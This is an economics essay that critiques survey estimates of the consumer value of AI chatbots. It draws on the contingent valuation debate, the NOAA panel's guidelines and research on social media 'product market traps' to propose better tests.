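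One could point to the history of Prince William Sound. In the years before the Exxon Valdez spill, the authorities dropped some of the main safety requirements, including tugs to escort the tankers, because they seemed expensive and unnecessary. The cost of a tug was easy to see, but nobody's accounts included the value of an unspoiled coast. After the spill the Coast Guard brought in escort tugs, and by 2010 the tugs had taken control of tankers in trouble four times.

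Leaving the value of the coast out of cost-benefit analysis made safety rules look too expensive. Leaving out consumer surplus from AI has the opposite effect. It makes safety rules look too cheap because it ignores what users would lose without their chatbots.

Diamond and Hausman would reply that an analyst can describe a cost without putting a figure on it. Officials can read that a rule would take a popular free tool from 115 million people and weigh that against the harm it would prevent, without pretending to know the loss in dollars. But they still have to decide whether the loss outweighs the benefit, so they use a rough number of their own without writing it down. A published estimate at least lets others check how it was made, though readers may forget this and take $172 billion in a table to be as solid as a payroll cost that an accountant has added up.

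*Choices* argues that if there are good reasons in principle to count a loss, the method would have to perform very badly before measurement problems justified leaving the loss out. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) argues more modestly that Hausman was not justified in dismissing the method, without claiming to settle the debate in its favor. The fairest reading of the evidence for environmental goods seems to be that some surveys produce answers consistent with people having values for those goods, others don't, and careful work makes such answers more likely.

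### What carries over to chatbots

Most of the damaging evidence concerns things that people never buy, use or think about much. Regulation's *Misleading Quantification* (1994) argues that when a value involves no use, there is no behavior on which to base an estimate. But people do use chatbots. In the March 2026 survey, 44% of respondents used AI regularly and another 41% occasionally. They know what they use it for and can remember how they managed before. Many have also had to decide whether a subscription was worth the price. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot every day is in a much better position to say what a month without it would cost her than a shopper in Atlanta is to put a price on a duck in Texas.

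The objection still has some force, because using a chatbot is different from selling one's access to it, and almost nobody has practice at selling access. The remaining 15% of respondents had used AI only once or twice, and their answers may be based on little more than the shoppers' were. The median WTA also rose 22-fold between the small survey of December 2024 and March 2026. Better models and new habits could explain the rise, but it could also have happened because respondents have no settled value for access and their answers shift easily.

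The amount of money people ask for to give up AI is not linked to the number of AI products they use, which also fits both accounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this to mean that the products are close substitutes. A critic would say that people put a price on "AI" in general and ignore how much of it they are giving up, as the shoppers may have done with the birds.

A scope test, which compares how people value more and less of the same thing, could help to tell these explanations apart. The published questionnaire doesn't include one, since the researchers vary the sum of money but not the amount of AI. By July 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues were also asking about everyday products, such as coffee. Those questions are useful for showing whether people value AI more than coffee, but they don't test scope.

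### Three scope tests for AI

Such tests would be cheap. The researchers could randomly split their next sample into groups and give each group a different version of the question. Using the same seven offers for every group would ensure that the range of offers did not cause any differences in the answers.

Half of the respondents would be offered money to give up only the chatbot they use most, and the other half to give up every AI tool. Most people who lost one chatbot could quickly switch to another, so the first group should accept much smaller sums. If the two groups refuse the same offers at the same rates, the critics have a strong case that people are valuing AI tools in general rather than the specific loss they were asked about.

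One test would be to ask separate groups about going without AI for a week, a month or a year. The March 2026 demand curve implies that 29% of users would refuse $100 to go without it for a month. If value rose in proportion to time, about 18% would refuse $100 for a week and 53% for a year. The results need not match these figures exactly, but the share should rise clearly with the length of time. If it stays near 29% in all three groups, respondents are ignoring how long they would go without AI. With about 640 people in each group, a third of the March sample, a clear rise would be easy to tell from chance.

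If this test showed that a year was worth only three times as much as a month, instead of twelve, the national total would fall from $172 billion to $43 billion.

**Today's models or last year's.** One group would go back to last year's models for a month, and the other would lose AI completely. People with real values should want some compensation for the downgrade, since customers do notice better models, but much less than for losing AI altogether. If they want as much for the downgrade, they are reacting to the mention of a loss, not its size. If they want nothing, better models probably didn't cause the median to double twice since 2024, though people learning to use them still could have.

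Passing all three would answer the charge that respondents make up their figures without regard to the question, but it would not show that the figures are the right size. Diamond and Hausman would still ask for an adding-up test. Researchers could run one more cleanly for chatbots than for lakes, because they can create the situation that respondents to an environmental survey have to imagine. They could pay some people to give up ChatGPT for a month and then ask how much more they would want to give up the remaining tools as well. The two amounts should add up to what a separate group wants for losing everything at once. For example, people might want $15 to give up ChatGPT and another $110 to give up the rest, since they would then have nothing to switch to, in which case the separate group should want $125. After the result with coffee and pizza, it would be sensible to run the same test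 on something with an ordinary price, such as video streaming services, and to count a failure against the AI surveys only if the gap is larger for chatbots.

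## The NOAA panel's middle position, and how the AI surveys measure up

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to write rules for calculating what a company owes for an oil spill. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for the oceans, had to write the rules and decide whether contingent valuation surveys could be used to calculate part of that amount. In 1992 its general counsel, Thomas Campbell, appointed six social scientists to advise it.

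Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel. Its other members were the economists Edward Leamer, Paul Portney and Roy Radner and the sociologist Howard Schuman, who had studied how small changes in a question's wording alter people's answers. NOAA wanted to know whether surveys could reliably measure lost passive use value, which, unlike the losses of fishermen or hotel owners, does not show up in prices and incomes.

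### A starting point, under strict rules

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, accepted much of the critics' case. They thought people overstate what they would pay when nothing is at stake, and they found it hard to explain the birds study as the result of consistent choices. They explained that consistency matters because an analyst can check a forecast of coffee sales against actual sales but has nothing to compare with a stated value for a seabird colony. If the answers do not agree with one another, there is little reason to think they correspond to anything real.

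However, the panel rejected the claim that survey answers contain no useful information. It concluded that surveys following strict guidelines were "reliable enough to be the starting point" of a court's assessment of damages. A judge or jury would hear the estimate together with other evidence, including the company's arguments that respondents had ignored other uses for their money. The estimate alone would not settle the damages or even confine them to a narrow range.

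The panel placed the burden of proof on the people who design a survey. It would call the findings unreliable if the survey had any of these faults:

- Many people refused to take part or skipped the valuation question.
- Answers responded too little to the size of the environmental damage.
- Respondents did not understand the task.
- Respondents did not believe that the environment would recover as described.
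- Nobody asked respondents to explain their votes, or their explanations did not mention the program's cost or value.

A survey did not have to follow every guideline to the letter, but one serious departure was enough to raise doubts about it.

### What the panel asked for, and why

The panel insisted on probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, because researchers can then generalize from the sample to the country. It would accept a quota sample only for testing different versions of a question, and only when researchers were looking for very large differences. It also preferred face-to-face interviews and thought mail surveys were unlikely to produce reliable values. Interviewers can hold people's attention and show them maps, whereas people can read a mailed questionnaire first and reply only if the subject interests them.

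Panel members agreed that compensation (WTA) is the correct measure for damage that has already happened, but they wanted researchers to ask what people would pay to prevent similar damage in future, because they expected respondents to name unrealistically high sums as compensation. The question should be a vote for or against a program at a stated cost in taxes. Americans already vote on things like school bonds, and someone who would refuse to pay $50 has no reason to vote yes at $50. An open-ended question encourages people with strong feelings to name a huge sum, because they lose nothing by doing so.

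Just before the vote, the interviewer should remind people of substitutes, such as other unspoiled coasts, and of what else they could do with their money. Someone might offer $50 to prevent one oil spill without thinking of the many other environmental problems that deserve as much. If they offered $50 for each, the total could exceed their income.

The panel recommended letting respondents give no answer. Schuman's research had shown that, on most attitude questions, almost a quarter of people choose "don't know" if the interviewer offers it but take a side if the interviewer doesn't. The panel also recommended asking people why they voted as they did. A man who votes no because he thinks the oil companies should pay may still value the coast highly, so his vote doesn't measure how much he values it.

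Where the right design was unclear, the panel wanted researchers to choose the option that would give the lower figure, to offset people's tendency to overstate what they would pay. Researchers also had to show that people would pay more to prevent greater damage, and to do this by asking separate groups, because someone who values both a small and a large program can easily see that the large one should get the higher figure. They should also average results from samples taken at different times, and a clear trend over time would cast doubt on the finding.

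These demands were expensive but possible to meet. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, reported the first study that followed the guidelines and included a scope test. To value the harm from chemical pollution off Southern California, one group of Californians considered a plan to help two species of birds and two of fish recover in 5 years instead of 50. Another group considered a plan to help only the fish, which would recover in 5 years instead of 15. On average, the first group was willing to pay $63.24 and the second $34.02. More than 70% of the people the researchers approached took part.

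The study shows that careful researchers can design a survey that passes the scope test, though NOAA paid for the study and its authors included the designers of the Alaska survey. It does not show that $29 is the right difference, because the two plans differed in both the number of species and the number of years saved.

### Which rules economists have since dropped

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) makes 23 recommendations that take account of two decades of research since the panel. Most of its twelve authors run such surveys themselves, so they are likely to be friendlier to the method than the panel was, but they give evidence for their changes.

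The clearest change concerns personal interviews, which they say few researchers ever adopted. They cite a review of 17 studies that found only minor differences between value estimates from internet surveys and those from other types of survey. But they keep the rule on sampling, warning that people who volunteer for online panels may differ from everyone else in ways that quotas for age or gender cannot correct. High-quality web surveys avoid this problem by mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses.

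They no longer think that every survey needs a "no answer" option. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1995), Carson, Hanemann and colleagues tested this rule by repeating the Alaska survey with an extra option, "would not vote". When they counted the people who chose it as voting against the program, the estimated value did not change.

Johnston and colleagues also revised the rule on WTP. They expect it to be the more practical measure in many cases, but they don't treat it as the default and ask researchers to justify whichever measure they choose. They would keep the referendum format for public goods where a vote is realistic. For private goods, such as a fishing trip or a purchase, they think asking about an individual choice may be better.

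They treat the scope test as one piece of evidence among several, and think no single test can show whether a survey is valid. The panel's standard was much stricter, because failing a scope test was enough for a survey to be considered unreliable.

They don't recommend that researchers favor low figures. The panel had good reason to want low figures in a lawsuit, where an exaggerated estimate would make the defendant pay too much. In a cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety rule, a deliberately low figure would favor regulation, so the agency needs the best estimate and a range around it.

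Several of the panel's guidelines make sense only for environmental damage, such as testing photographs of injured animals or waiting long enough after an accident for people to believe that a beach will fully recover. Johnston and colleagues add that their own recommendations should not bind studies of private goods where they do not fit. The panel's rules on sampling, clear descriptions, reasons for answers and full reporting do apply to surveys about chatbots.

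### The AI questionnaire against the guidelines

The table compares the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues with the panel's main guidelines.

| Guideline | What the AI survey did | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Quota sample of paid online volunteers | A lot, because quotas do not correct for enthusiasm about AI |
| High response rate | Paper gives no response rate | Somewhat, because nobody can tell who chose not to take part |
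| Personal interview | Online form with a median time of 3 minutes 15 seconds | Little for the online format, more for the speed |
| WTP question | WTA question | A lot for the size of the figure, though WTA suits a loss |
| Vote at a stated cost | One yes/no question about a random sum | Little, because an individual choice suits a private good |
| Accurate description | "Any AI tool" in the questionnaire, "all AI tools" in the text | A lot, until the researchers say which wording people saw |
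| Reminder of substitutes | No reminder | Probably a lot, because a reminder would tend to lower the answers |
| Reminder of budget | No reminder | Little, because respondents would receive money |
| "No answer" option | Yes or no only | Possibly a lot |
| Follow-up question on reasons | No follow-up | A lot |
| Conservative choices | Average stops at $500, but the question is about WTA | Mixed, because the two choices pull in opposite directions |
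| Response to scope | No test | A lot |
| Check on understanding | Attention checks only | Somewhat |
| Breakdowns by type of respondent | Results by income, age, usage and other traits | Complies |
| Published wording | Full questionnaire in the appendix | Complies |

The sample may also be too old. The researchers set quotas to match all American adults, but they want to describe AI users, who are probably younger. Of their respondents, 36.5% were 55 or older. Older respondents valued AI more, by about $6 a month at the median for each standard deviation of age, so having too many of them would raise the estimate a little. To get the national total, the researchers then apply this sample's average only to users under 65. They could correct the mismatch by weighting the answers to match the ages of those users.

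A short questionnaire does less harm here than in a survey about an oil spill. The Alaska interviewers needed 40 minutes because most people knew little about Prince William Sound, while chatbot users already know the product. But the AI questionnaire has 17 questions, and a typical respondent spent about 11 seconds on each. People can recognize a good offer in that time, but they can hardly think through a month of work without AI.

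Passing the attention checks does not show that respondents understood what they would be giving up. Almost everyone (99.7%) passed the explicit check, but it only required them to follow an instruction to select "Never". The valuation question names four chatbots and does not mention image generators such as Midjourney, which the first question gives as an example of generative AI. It also doesn't explain whether people could still use AI provided by their employer or search engine. The paper does not describe any focus groups or test interviews, which could have revealed how people read the question. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, although the 1993 panel was skeptical that focus groups were essential.

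Researchers could easily remind respondents of substitutes by stating, just before the question, that people would still have search engines, reference books and colleagues. Economic theory assumes that people consider these alternatives without prompting, but the panel doubted that they do. Giving the reminder to a random half of the sample would show whether the panel was right.

### What a "no" means

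The missing "no answer" option may matter more in the AI survey than it did in Alaska. Johnston and colleagues cite studies in which people who would have chosen "no answer" voted no when that option was missing. In a vote on a new tax, this lowers the estimate, since a "no" means the program is not worth its cost. In the AI survey, a "no" means refusing the money, so the same shift raises the estimate.

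Suppose that 10% of the respondents had no real view and said no to whatever sum they saw. The researchers would count each of them as valuing AI at $500 a month, the highest offer, which adds $50 to the average across the whole sample. The average for everyone else would be

($124.50 − 0.10 × $500) / 0.90 = about $83,

and the national total would fall from $172 billion to about $115 billion if the average of $83 applied to all users. The true share of such respondents is unknown. It can't be much above 12%, because only 12% refused $500, and some of those people probably do value AI that highly. Yea-saying would pull the estimate in the other direction.

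An open-ended follow-up question, "Why did you answer yes or no?", would help separate these groups and add less than a minute to the survey. Someone who turns down $500 may earn much more than that with AI's help. Others may not trust the offer, may be unable to comply because their employer requires them to use AI, or may dislike the idea of being paid to stop. Only the first reason is clear evidence of a high value. Answers can also understate the value, as when someone who resents AI companies accepts $1 to make a point.

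### Who has to prove what

By the panel's standard, the AI survey has not met the burden of proof. The paper gives no response rate and includes no scope test, no check that respondents understood the valuation question, and no reasons for their answers. The estimate may still be right, but the researchers have not yet collected the evidence that would show whether it is, and most of that evidence would be cheap to collect.

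The researchers call their approach a starting point for measuring consumer gains. The panel used the same phrase, but for surveys that had already followed its guidelines, and it expected opponents to challenge them in court. Researchers tracking AI's value from year to year do not need to meet the standard of a lawsuit. A regulator that uses the $172 billion estimate in a cost-benefit analysis is making a stronger claim and should have to defend the survey itself.

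The panel also suggested that both sides in a lawsuit approve the key features of a survey before anyone runs it. A regulator could likewise ask AI companies and safety groups to agree on a questionnaire in advance. Each side would then find it harder to attack the method merely because it disliked the result.

The survey does well on openness. The researchers published the full questionnaire, the sample's demographics and a detailed breakdown of who values AI most. Because the questionnaire is public, readers can see that its wording differs from the main text.

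### Time trends when the product keeps improving

The panel thought that a clear trend in a survey's results over time would cast doubt on its reliability. Carson and colleagues repeated the 1991 Alaska survey in 1993 with new respondents and obtained an average of $52.81, compared with $52.80 in the original. The median value of AI, by contrast, rose 22-fold between December 2024 and March 2026.

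Mechanically applying the panel's test to the AI surveys would be unfair. The program to protect Prince William Sound was the same in both years, so a large change in its value would have been suspicious. But chatbots improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and people learned new uses for them, so critics could reasonably have asked whether respondents were paying attention if the value had not changed at all.

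But one could use this argument to excuse any rise, whatever its cause. Changes in the sample, changes in the range of offers, or growing publicity about AI could also have raised the figures.

Chance also affects comparisons between surveys. Johnston and colleagues recommend reporting how precise each estimate is, but the AI paper gives no margin of error for its average of $124.50. A rough calculation from the published demand curve puts the margin at about $12 in either direction, even if the respondents were a true random sample. With the same $400 limit in both years, the average rises by only about $8 between 2025 and 2026, which chance alone could easily explain. Chance could also explain the slight fall between March and July 2026, but the rise in the median is too large for chance to explain.

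Better evidence would come from also asking about a product that changes little. The panel suggested that people compare an environmental loss with familiar goods, such as clothes or small appliances, because market researchers are better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. The Stanford team's newer questions about coffee and other everyday products could be used this way. Suppose the average value that respondents placed on AI doubled from one survey to the next. If the value they placed on coffee stayed the same, AI probably did become more valuable. If it also doubled, something about the survey or its respondents must have changed.

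The researchers could also run two surveys a few weeks apart, with no major new model in between. The results should be almost the same, as they were in Alaska. A large gap would show that the answers vary widely even when the product hasn't changed.

Averaging surveys from different times needs care for the same reason. An average of the 2024 and 2026 surveys would describe a chatbot that nobody uses any more. Averaging two surveys from the same few months would reduce chance errors without mixing very different products, but the result would still go out of date quickly. If a rule takes two years to come into force, the regulator needs to know what the tools will be worth then, which no survey of today's users can measure directly.

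## The third position: sincere answers to the wrong question

Even if Brynjolfsson and colleagues fixed every fault the NOAA panel would have found in their survey, and users still wanted an average of $124.50 to go without AI for a month, a regulator who believed every answer could misjudge what a rule would cost. Respondents were asked about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A rule that withdrew a chatbot would take it from everyone, and a student who loses a chatbot along with the rest of her class is in a different position from one who loses it alone.

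People's answers may also include the temporary discomfort of breaking a habit, or leave out benefits they are embarrassed to admit. Respondents can make both mistakes while answering sincerely, so a better questionnaire of the same kind would not remove them.

### Paying for everyone to leave

Economists usually value a product by comparing a person's life with it and without it, while other people's use stays the same. Let u(1, X) be how well off someone is, in dollars, when they use a free product and a share X of other people use it too. Let u(0, X) be how well off they are if they go without. The usual consumer surplus is

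u(1, X) − u(0, X).

If nobody had the product, the person would be at u(0, 0). Taking that as the zero point, the product's existence is worth u(1, X) to its user. The two measures differ by u(0, X), the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use the product. Most studies assume this effect is zero. If it is negative, a person can gain from using a product and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

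They looked for such traps among American college students in the summer of 2023. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who made three sets of choices about going without the app for four weeks:

1. Leaving alone. Students chose between keeping their account and taking a sum of money to deactivate it, while everyone else stayed.
2. Leaving when others leave. They made the same choice on the assumption that the researchers had already asked all participating students at their university to deactivate, for money.
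3. Everyone leaving. They chose whether all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate. They could demand money for this or give up money to make it happen, and the researchers would pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss.

The researchers used a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
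|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted when others left too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users who would rather live in a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

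The average TikTok user was therefore $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app, but would have been another $55 worse off by quitting alone. By the formula, being the only one without TikTok was worth −$24 − $55 = −$79, so using the app was the better of two bad options. When the researchers asked users who wanted a world without the app why they stayed on it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out.

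The usual measure also assigns no loss to people who don't use a product. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy summary of the research, reports that the average student, counting non-users, would pay $43 for everyone to leave TikTok.

There are good reasons not to take these dollar figures literally. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love an app are probably less willing to risk losing it. The researchers never recruited enough students at any university to deactivate everyone's accounts. They concede that their instructions came close to deception, although students on average put the chance of the Instagram shutdown going ahead at 45%. A third of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, but 60% chose a campus without it when money was involved. The median Instagram user still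 valued that app's existence at $10.

The basic finding looks more reliable than the dollar amounts. Students who wanted to quit an app on their own could not say they would pay to do so, which might have inflated the average payment for quitting alone. The researchers therefore assumed that everyone who asked for no payment valued the app at −$210, the lowest figure possible, and the average was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also ran the experiment on map apps. People valued these less when everyone would lose them, which might reflect a general dislike of phones or big technology companies, but the value stayed large and positive.

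Ordinary surveys of the same platforms produce very different totals. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, including Collis, 2026) used choices with real payments to value Instagram at $91 per user per month, and put the annual US surplus from each of four platforms at between $53 billion and $215 billion. Its participants were a broad sample of adults, which explains some of the gap. But even with identical samples, one study could find a large benefit and the other a loss, because they compare the present with different alternatives. Someone deciding whether to delete an account should use the first kind of estimate, and a government deciding whether to ban the app should use the second.

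### Where AI use is a race

Aral and colleagues attribute 8.1% to 23.7% of a platform's value to the user's own connections. Chatbots have no friend lists, so the fear of missing a party or a joke matters less. If there is an AI trap, it probably comes from competition.

Job applications are a plausible example. Imagine that 100 people apply for a job, and each would want $20 to write the application without AI while the others used it. Adding up their answers would give a total loss of $2,000. Suppose that $5 of each person's $20 is for the time AI saves and $15 is for the risk of looking worse than the other applicants. If nobody had AI, no applicant would look worse for lacking it, and the total loss would be $500.

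Employers may also lose a useful signal. A carefully tailored letter used to show that the applicant had spent time on it, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes research by Jesse Silbert and Anaïs Galdin on an online marketplace for freelancers where this kind of signal broke down after generative AI arrived. If employers now choose less well, AI has made part of the market worse, even though each applicant is better off using it.

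The same can be true of coursework when students compete for grades or places. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student* (2026), which surveyed university students about AI study companions, identifies pressure to adopt them to avoid a disadvantage and predicts that even skeptical students will do so as a result. But a student who uses a chatbot to understand calculus also learns some calculus, and she would keep that benefit even if her classmates had the same help.

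The workplace is harder to judge. An accountant who is the only one in her office without AI may fall behind and lose her bonus. That part of her loss would disappear if her colleagues lost AI too, but her clients would still get their accounts later or pay more for them. Workers might all prefer an office where nobody used AI, but their clients could lose more than the workers gain.

Looking up a recipe with a chatbot puts no pressure on anyone else. Other people's use can even help someone who has no chatbot, as when a neighbor uses one to explain a confusing lease to them. In that case u(0, X) is positive, and the private figure is too low.

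### A test with parents

The closest test of an AI trap is in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). Its main experiment asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, which normally cost $60. Each parent gave four answers, assuming that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One in every 100 parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the share closest to the actual one.

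Parents offered $1.83 more for each extra 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. Going from 20% to 80% raised the average offer by about $11, or more than 60%. So more than a third of the average offer at 80% depended on how many other teenagers used AI.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students with AI access later scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered just as much for the plan. But 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. When asked why they still let their own child use AI, parents who favored a ban most often said that the child would otherwise fall behind.

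Parents seem to have been responding to competition rather than taking other families' use as a sign that AI is good. When separate groups were told that different shares of teenagers used AI, parents who heard the higher share did not rate AI's quality significantly higher or oppose a ban more.

The size of the effect is less certain. Each parent filled in all four amounts on one page, so they could easily guess that the amounts were supposed to rise. The researchers also excluded the half of recruits who failed a question about how the payment worked. Most important for valuing AI, no parent had to put a price on a ban. Saying yes to a world without AI in schools costs nothing, so a parent might say yes but be unwilling to pay $5 for it.

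A similar effect could still reduce the estimates for adults considerably. If half of AI's value to users comes from work and study, and a third of that half reflects competition with other users, the national total of $172 billion would fall by a sixth, to about $144 billion. There are also about 91 million people under 65 who do not use AI, and if other people's use cost each of them $10 a month, the total would fall by another $11 billion.

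Competition is less likely to explain why the median value of AI rose between 2025 and 2026. The share of adults using AI hardly grew between August 2025 and the end of that year, so people had about as many rivals using it as before. But existing users may have come to rely on AI for more of their work, which would put more pressure on everyone else.

### When everyone has to find an alternative

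When everyone loses a tool at once, what they can replace it with also changes. In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok looked likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would have to be paid to give up another app for four weeks. They compared the answers for a nationwide ban with the answers if only the respondent left TikTok.

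Snapchat, which people mainly use to message friends, shows the difference most clearly. When respondents imagined leaving TikTok alone, about equal numbers valued Snapchat more and less. Under a ban, the share who valued it more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. Instagram and YouTube also gained more value under a ban than when respondents left alone. People expected their friends and favorite video makers to move with them if TikTok were banned.

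Something similar could soften the loss of AI. If one accountant gives up chatbots, her manager still sets deadlines for people who have them, and few people are left on the forums where she used to ask questions. If everyone gave them up, her deadlines would lengthen and people would return to the forums. But some alternatives would get worse, because tutors and editors could easily take on one more customer but could serve millions more only at much higher prices. Individual answers are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a ban, even for uses that involve no rivalry, and may be too high or too low.

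### A month without Facebook

People can also misjudge what they themselves would lose. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They also knew less about the news, had less polarized political views and reported greater well-being.

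People who left Facebook for a month used it much less after the experiment and valued it less than people who had not left. The researchers concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. Before the experiment, users were putting a price on a month without Facebook, which most of them had probably not experienced for years. Some may have found the month easier than they expected. Others may have wanted Facebook less because they had stopped checking it.

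These explanations affect a cost-benefit analysis differently. If people simply misjudged the month, the later, better-informed figure should replace the earlier one. If a habit had worn off, the earlier figure was right for the first weeks but wrong for the rest of the year. Suppose $40 of the $124.50 a month that AI users want is for the one-time trouble of adjusting. A year without AI would cost the average user 12 × $84.50 + $40 = $1,054, and the national total would be about $122 billion instead of $172 billion.

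Habit also makes self-control problems worse. In a later field experiment, summarized in a Brookings brief (2026), Allcott and two co-authors attributed about a third of participants' social media use to such problems. This doesn't mean that a third of the stated value is false, because someone who scrolls for an hour longer than they meant to may know that the hour is worthless, and so ask for no money to give it up.

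Some people might even pay for help to stop using AI. The AI survey's average can't reflect this because it counts no one's value as less than zero. Most of the 27% of users who would give up AI for $1 probably use it very little. But even if all of them would pay $20 to be rid of it, the average would fall by only about $5.

It is unclear how much of the Facebook result carries over to chatbots. Facebook mostly fills spare time, and the month before an election may have been a good time to be off it. Someone who uses AI to write reports would have to write them another way without it, and might value it more after a month of doing so. Chatbots that people talk to about their feelings are closer to Facebook. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with a chatbot or a human listener, sometimes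 not the one they had chosen. Talking to the chatbot shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. If five minutes can shift preferences, what someone would pay after two years of daily use depends partly on that use.

### Value that people hide

Embarrassment can make a sincere answer too low. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, surveyed 1,989 Americans online about five uses of chatbots: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. They showed each person versions of a chatbot that differed in features such as price and privacy, and inferred each feature's value from the answers.

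Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making the chatbot free increased interest sharply, but less for friendship and romance. The researchers take this to mean that people worry about what using a chatbot for these purposes would suggest about them, and that no price cut can remove this worry.

To estimate how much stigma suppresses demand, Ash and colleagues also asked people how interested they thought others would be. A man who would like an AI girlfriend may deny it, but he has less reason to deny that other men would. People expected more interest from others than they reported themselves, and the gap was widest for the least popular uses. Ash and colleagues treat this gap as demand that stigma had suppressed. Adding it back changed the consumer surplus from a free romantic companion from negative to positive. They describe this as the mirror image of the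 social media trap, where a surplus that looks positive turns out to be negative.

This correction depends on people judging others accurately. They may overestimate the demand for AI romance because news stories about it are memorable, in which case the gap would measure their mistake. It also matters whether shame affects only the answers or the experience too. Someone who hides a harmless pleasure from an interviewer has understated its value. But if he would also feel ashamed every evening he used the companion, that shame lowers the companion's value to him and should stay in the calculation.

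Stigma probably has little effect on the $172 billion estimate, since refusing money to give up "all AI tools" doesn't reveal what someone uses them for. Some workers may still play down their reliance on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) treats concern about one's image at work as an obstacle to using it. Stigma would matter much more for a rule on companion chatbots. An agency that asked users directly how much they valued such a chatbot could easily conclude that a ban would cost nothing.

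### Whose choices count

Many economists are wary of all these corrections. Under the principle of consumer sovereignty, each person is the best judge of their own good, so an analyst should add up what people want without deciding which of their wants are genuine. Correcting for habit lowers the estimated value of AI and correcting for stigma raises it, so an official who already favors or opposes a rule could pick whichever correction supports their position.

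A serious objection to adjusting for habit is that almost every taste is partly a habit, including a taste for novels or black coffee. Economists do not discount the price of coffee because drinkers get headaches when they stop. The Facebook users who valued it less after a month away were not obviously better judges of its value. They knew more about life without Facebook, but they had also lost touch with what it offered.

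The objection has much less force against the idea of a collective trap. Bursztyn and colleagues offered students a choice that no individual normally has, between a campus with TikTok and one without, and accepted their answers. A defender of consumer sovereignty should respect that choice as much as the decision to keep an account. With AI, however, the choice also affects people who don't make it. Students or translators may want their own group to stop using AI, but that does not show that the public would be better off if they did.

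### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could test whether the private figure is too high or too low by varying who gives up AI, when respondents answer, and who can see their answers.

| Test | Private figure too high if | Private figure too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separate groups about losing AI alone and about everyone losing it | People want less money when everyone loses it | People want more money when everyone loses it |
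| Ask non-users about other people's use | They would pay for it to stop | They would want compensation if it stopped |
| Ask for valuations before and after a month without AI | Values fall and stay lower | Values rise |
| Compare private answers with answers that others will see | People claim more value when others can see | People admit more value in private |

Asking about everyone losing AI is the most useful test, since a regulator's decision affects everyone. Researchers could run this test with real stakes inside one college course or one firm. Organizing a group is feasible: more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates, almost 11%, joined a challenge to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. That challenge had no control group. An AI version could randomly assign whole courses to go without chatbots and ask students, before and after, how much they would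 need to be paid to quit alone and to quit together. It should also ask about map apps or another product with few rivals, to show how much of any drop in the payment for quitting together comes from a general dislike of technology.

The results would have to be separated by use. If students want $60 to give up AI for coursework on their own but $10 when the whole class gives it up, most of the private value of that use comes from competing with classmates. The same students might want $8 to give up AI for recipes and travel plans, whether or not their classmates did the same. An average over both uses would hide this difference, and so would a month in which people gave up AI only in their spare time. Experiments in which people go without a chatbot, such as one on ChatGPT in 2026, can help measure habit, but they cannot detect a trap if each participant stops while everyone around them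 continues.

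## Do people act as they answer?

The March 2026 survey involved no real money, so people who turned down $500 lost nothing, and people who accepted $20 did not have to stop using their chatbot. Hypothetical bias is the gap between answers like these and what people do when the money is real. It is the first point on which evidence can decide between the surveys' defenders and their critics. Researchers can measure it by asking one group a question with nothing at stake, asking another group the same question with real money, and dividing the first result by the second.

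### Two ratios that seem to disagree

Hausman's complaint that people overstate what they would pay comes from experiments that compare hypothetical with real payments. Economists have widely believed that people overstate by a factor of two or three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies that had measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay (WTP) with the same method. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35, so a person who would really pay $20 would typically have said $27. A minority of the ratios were far larger, so critics and defenders of these surveys can both cite the same data.

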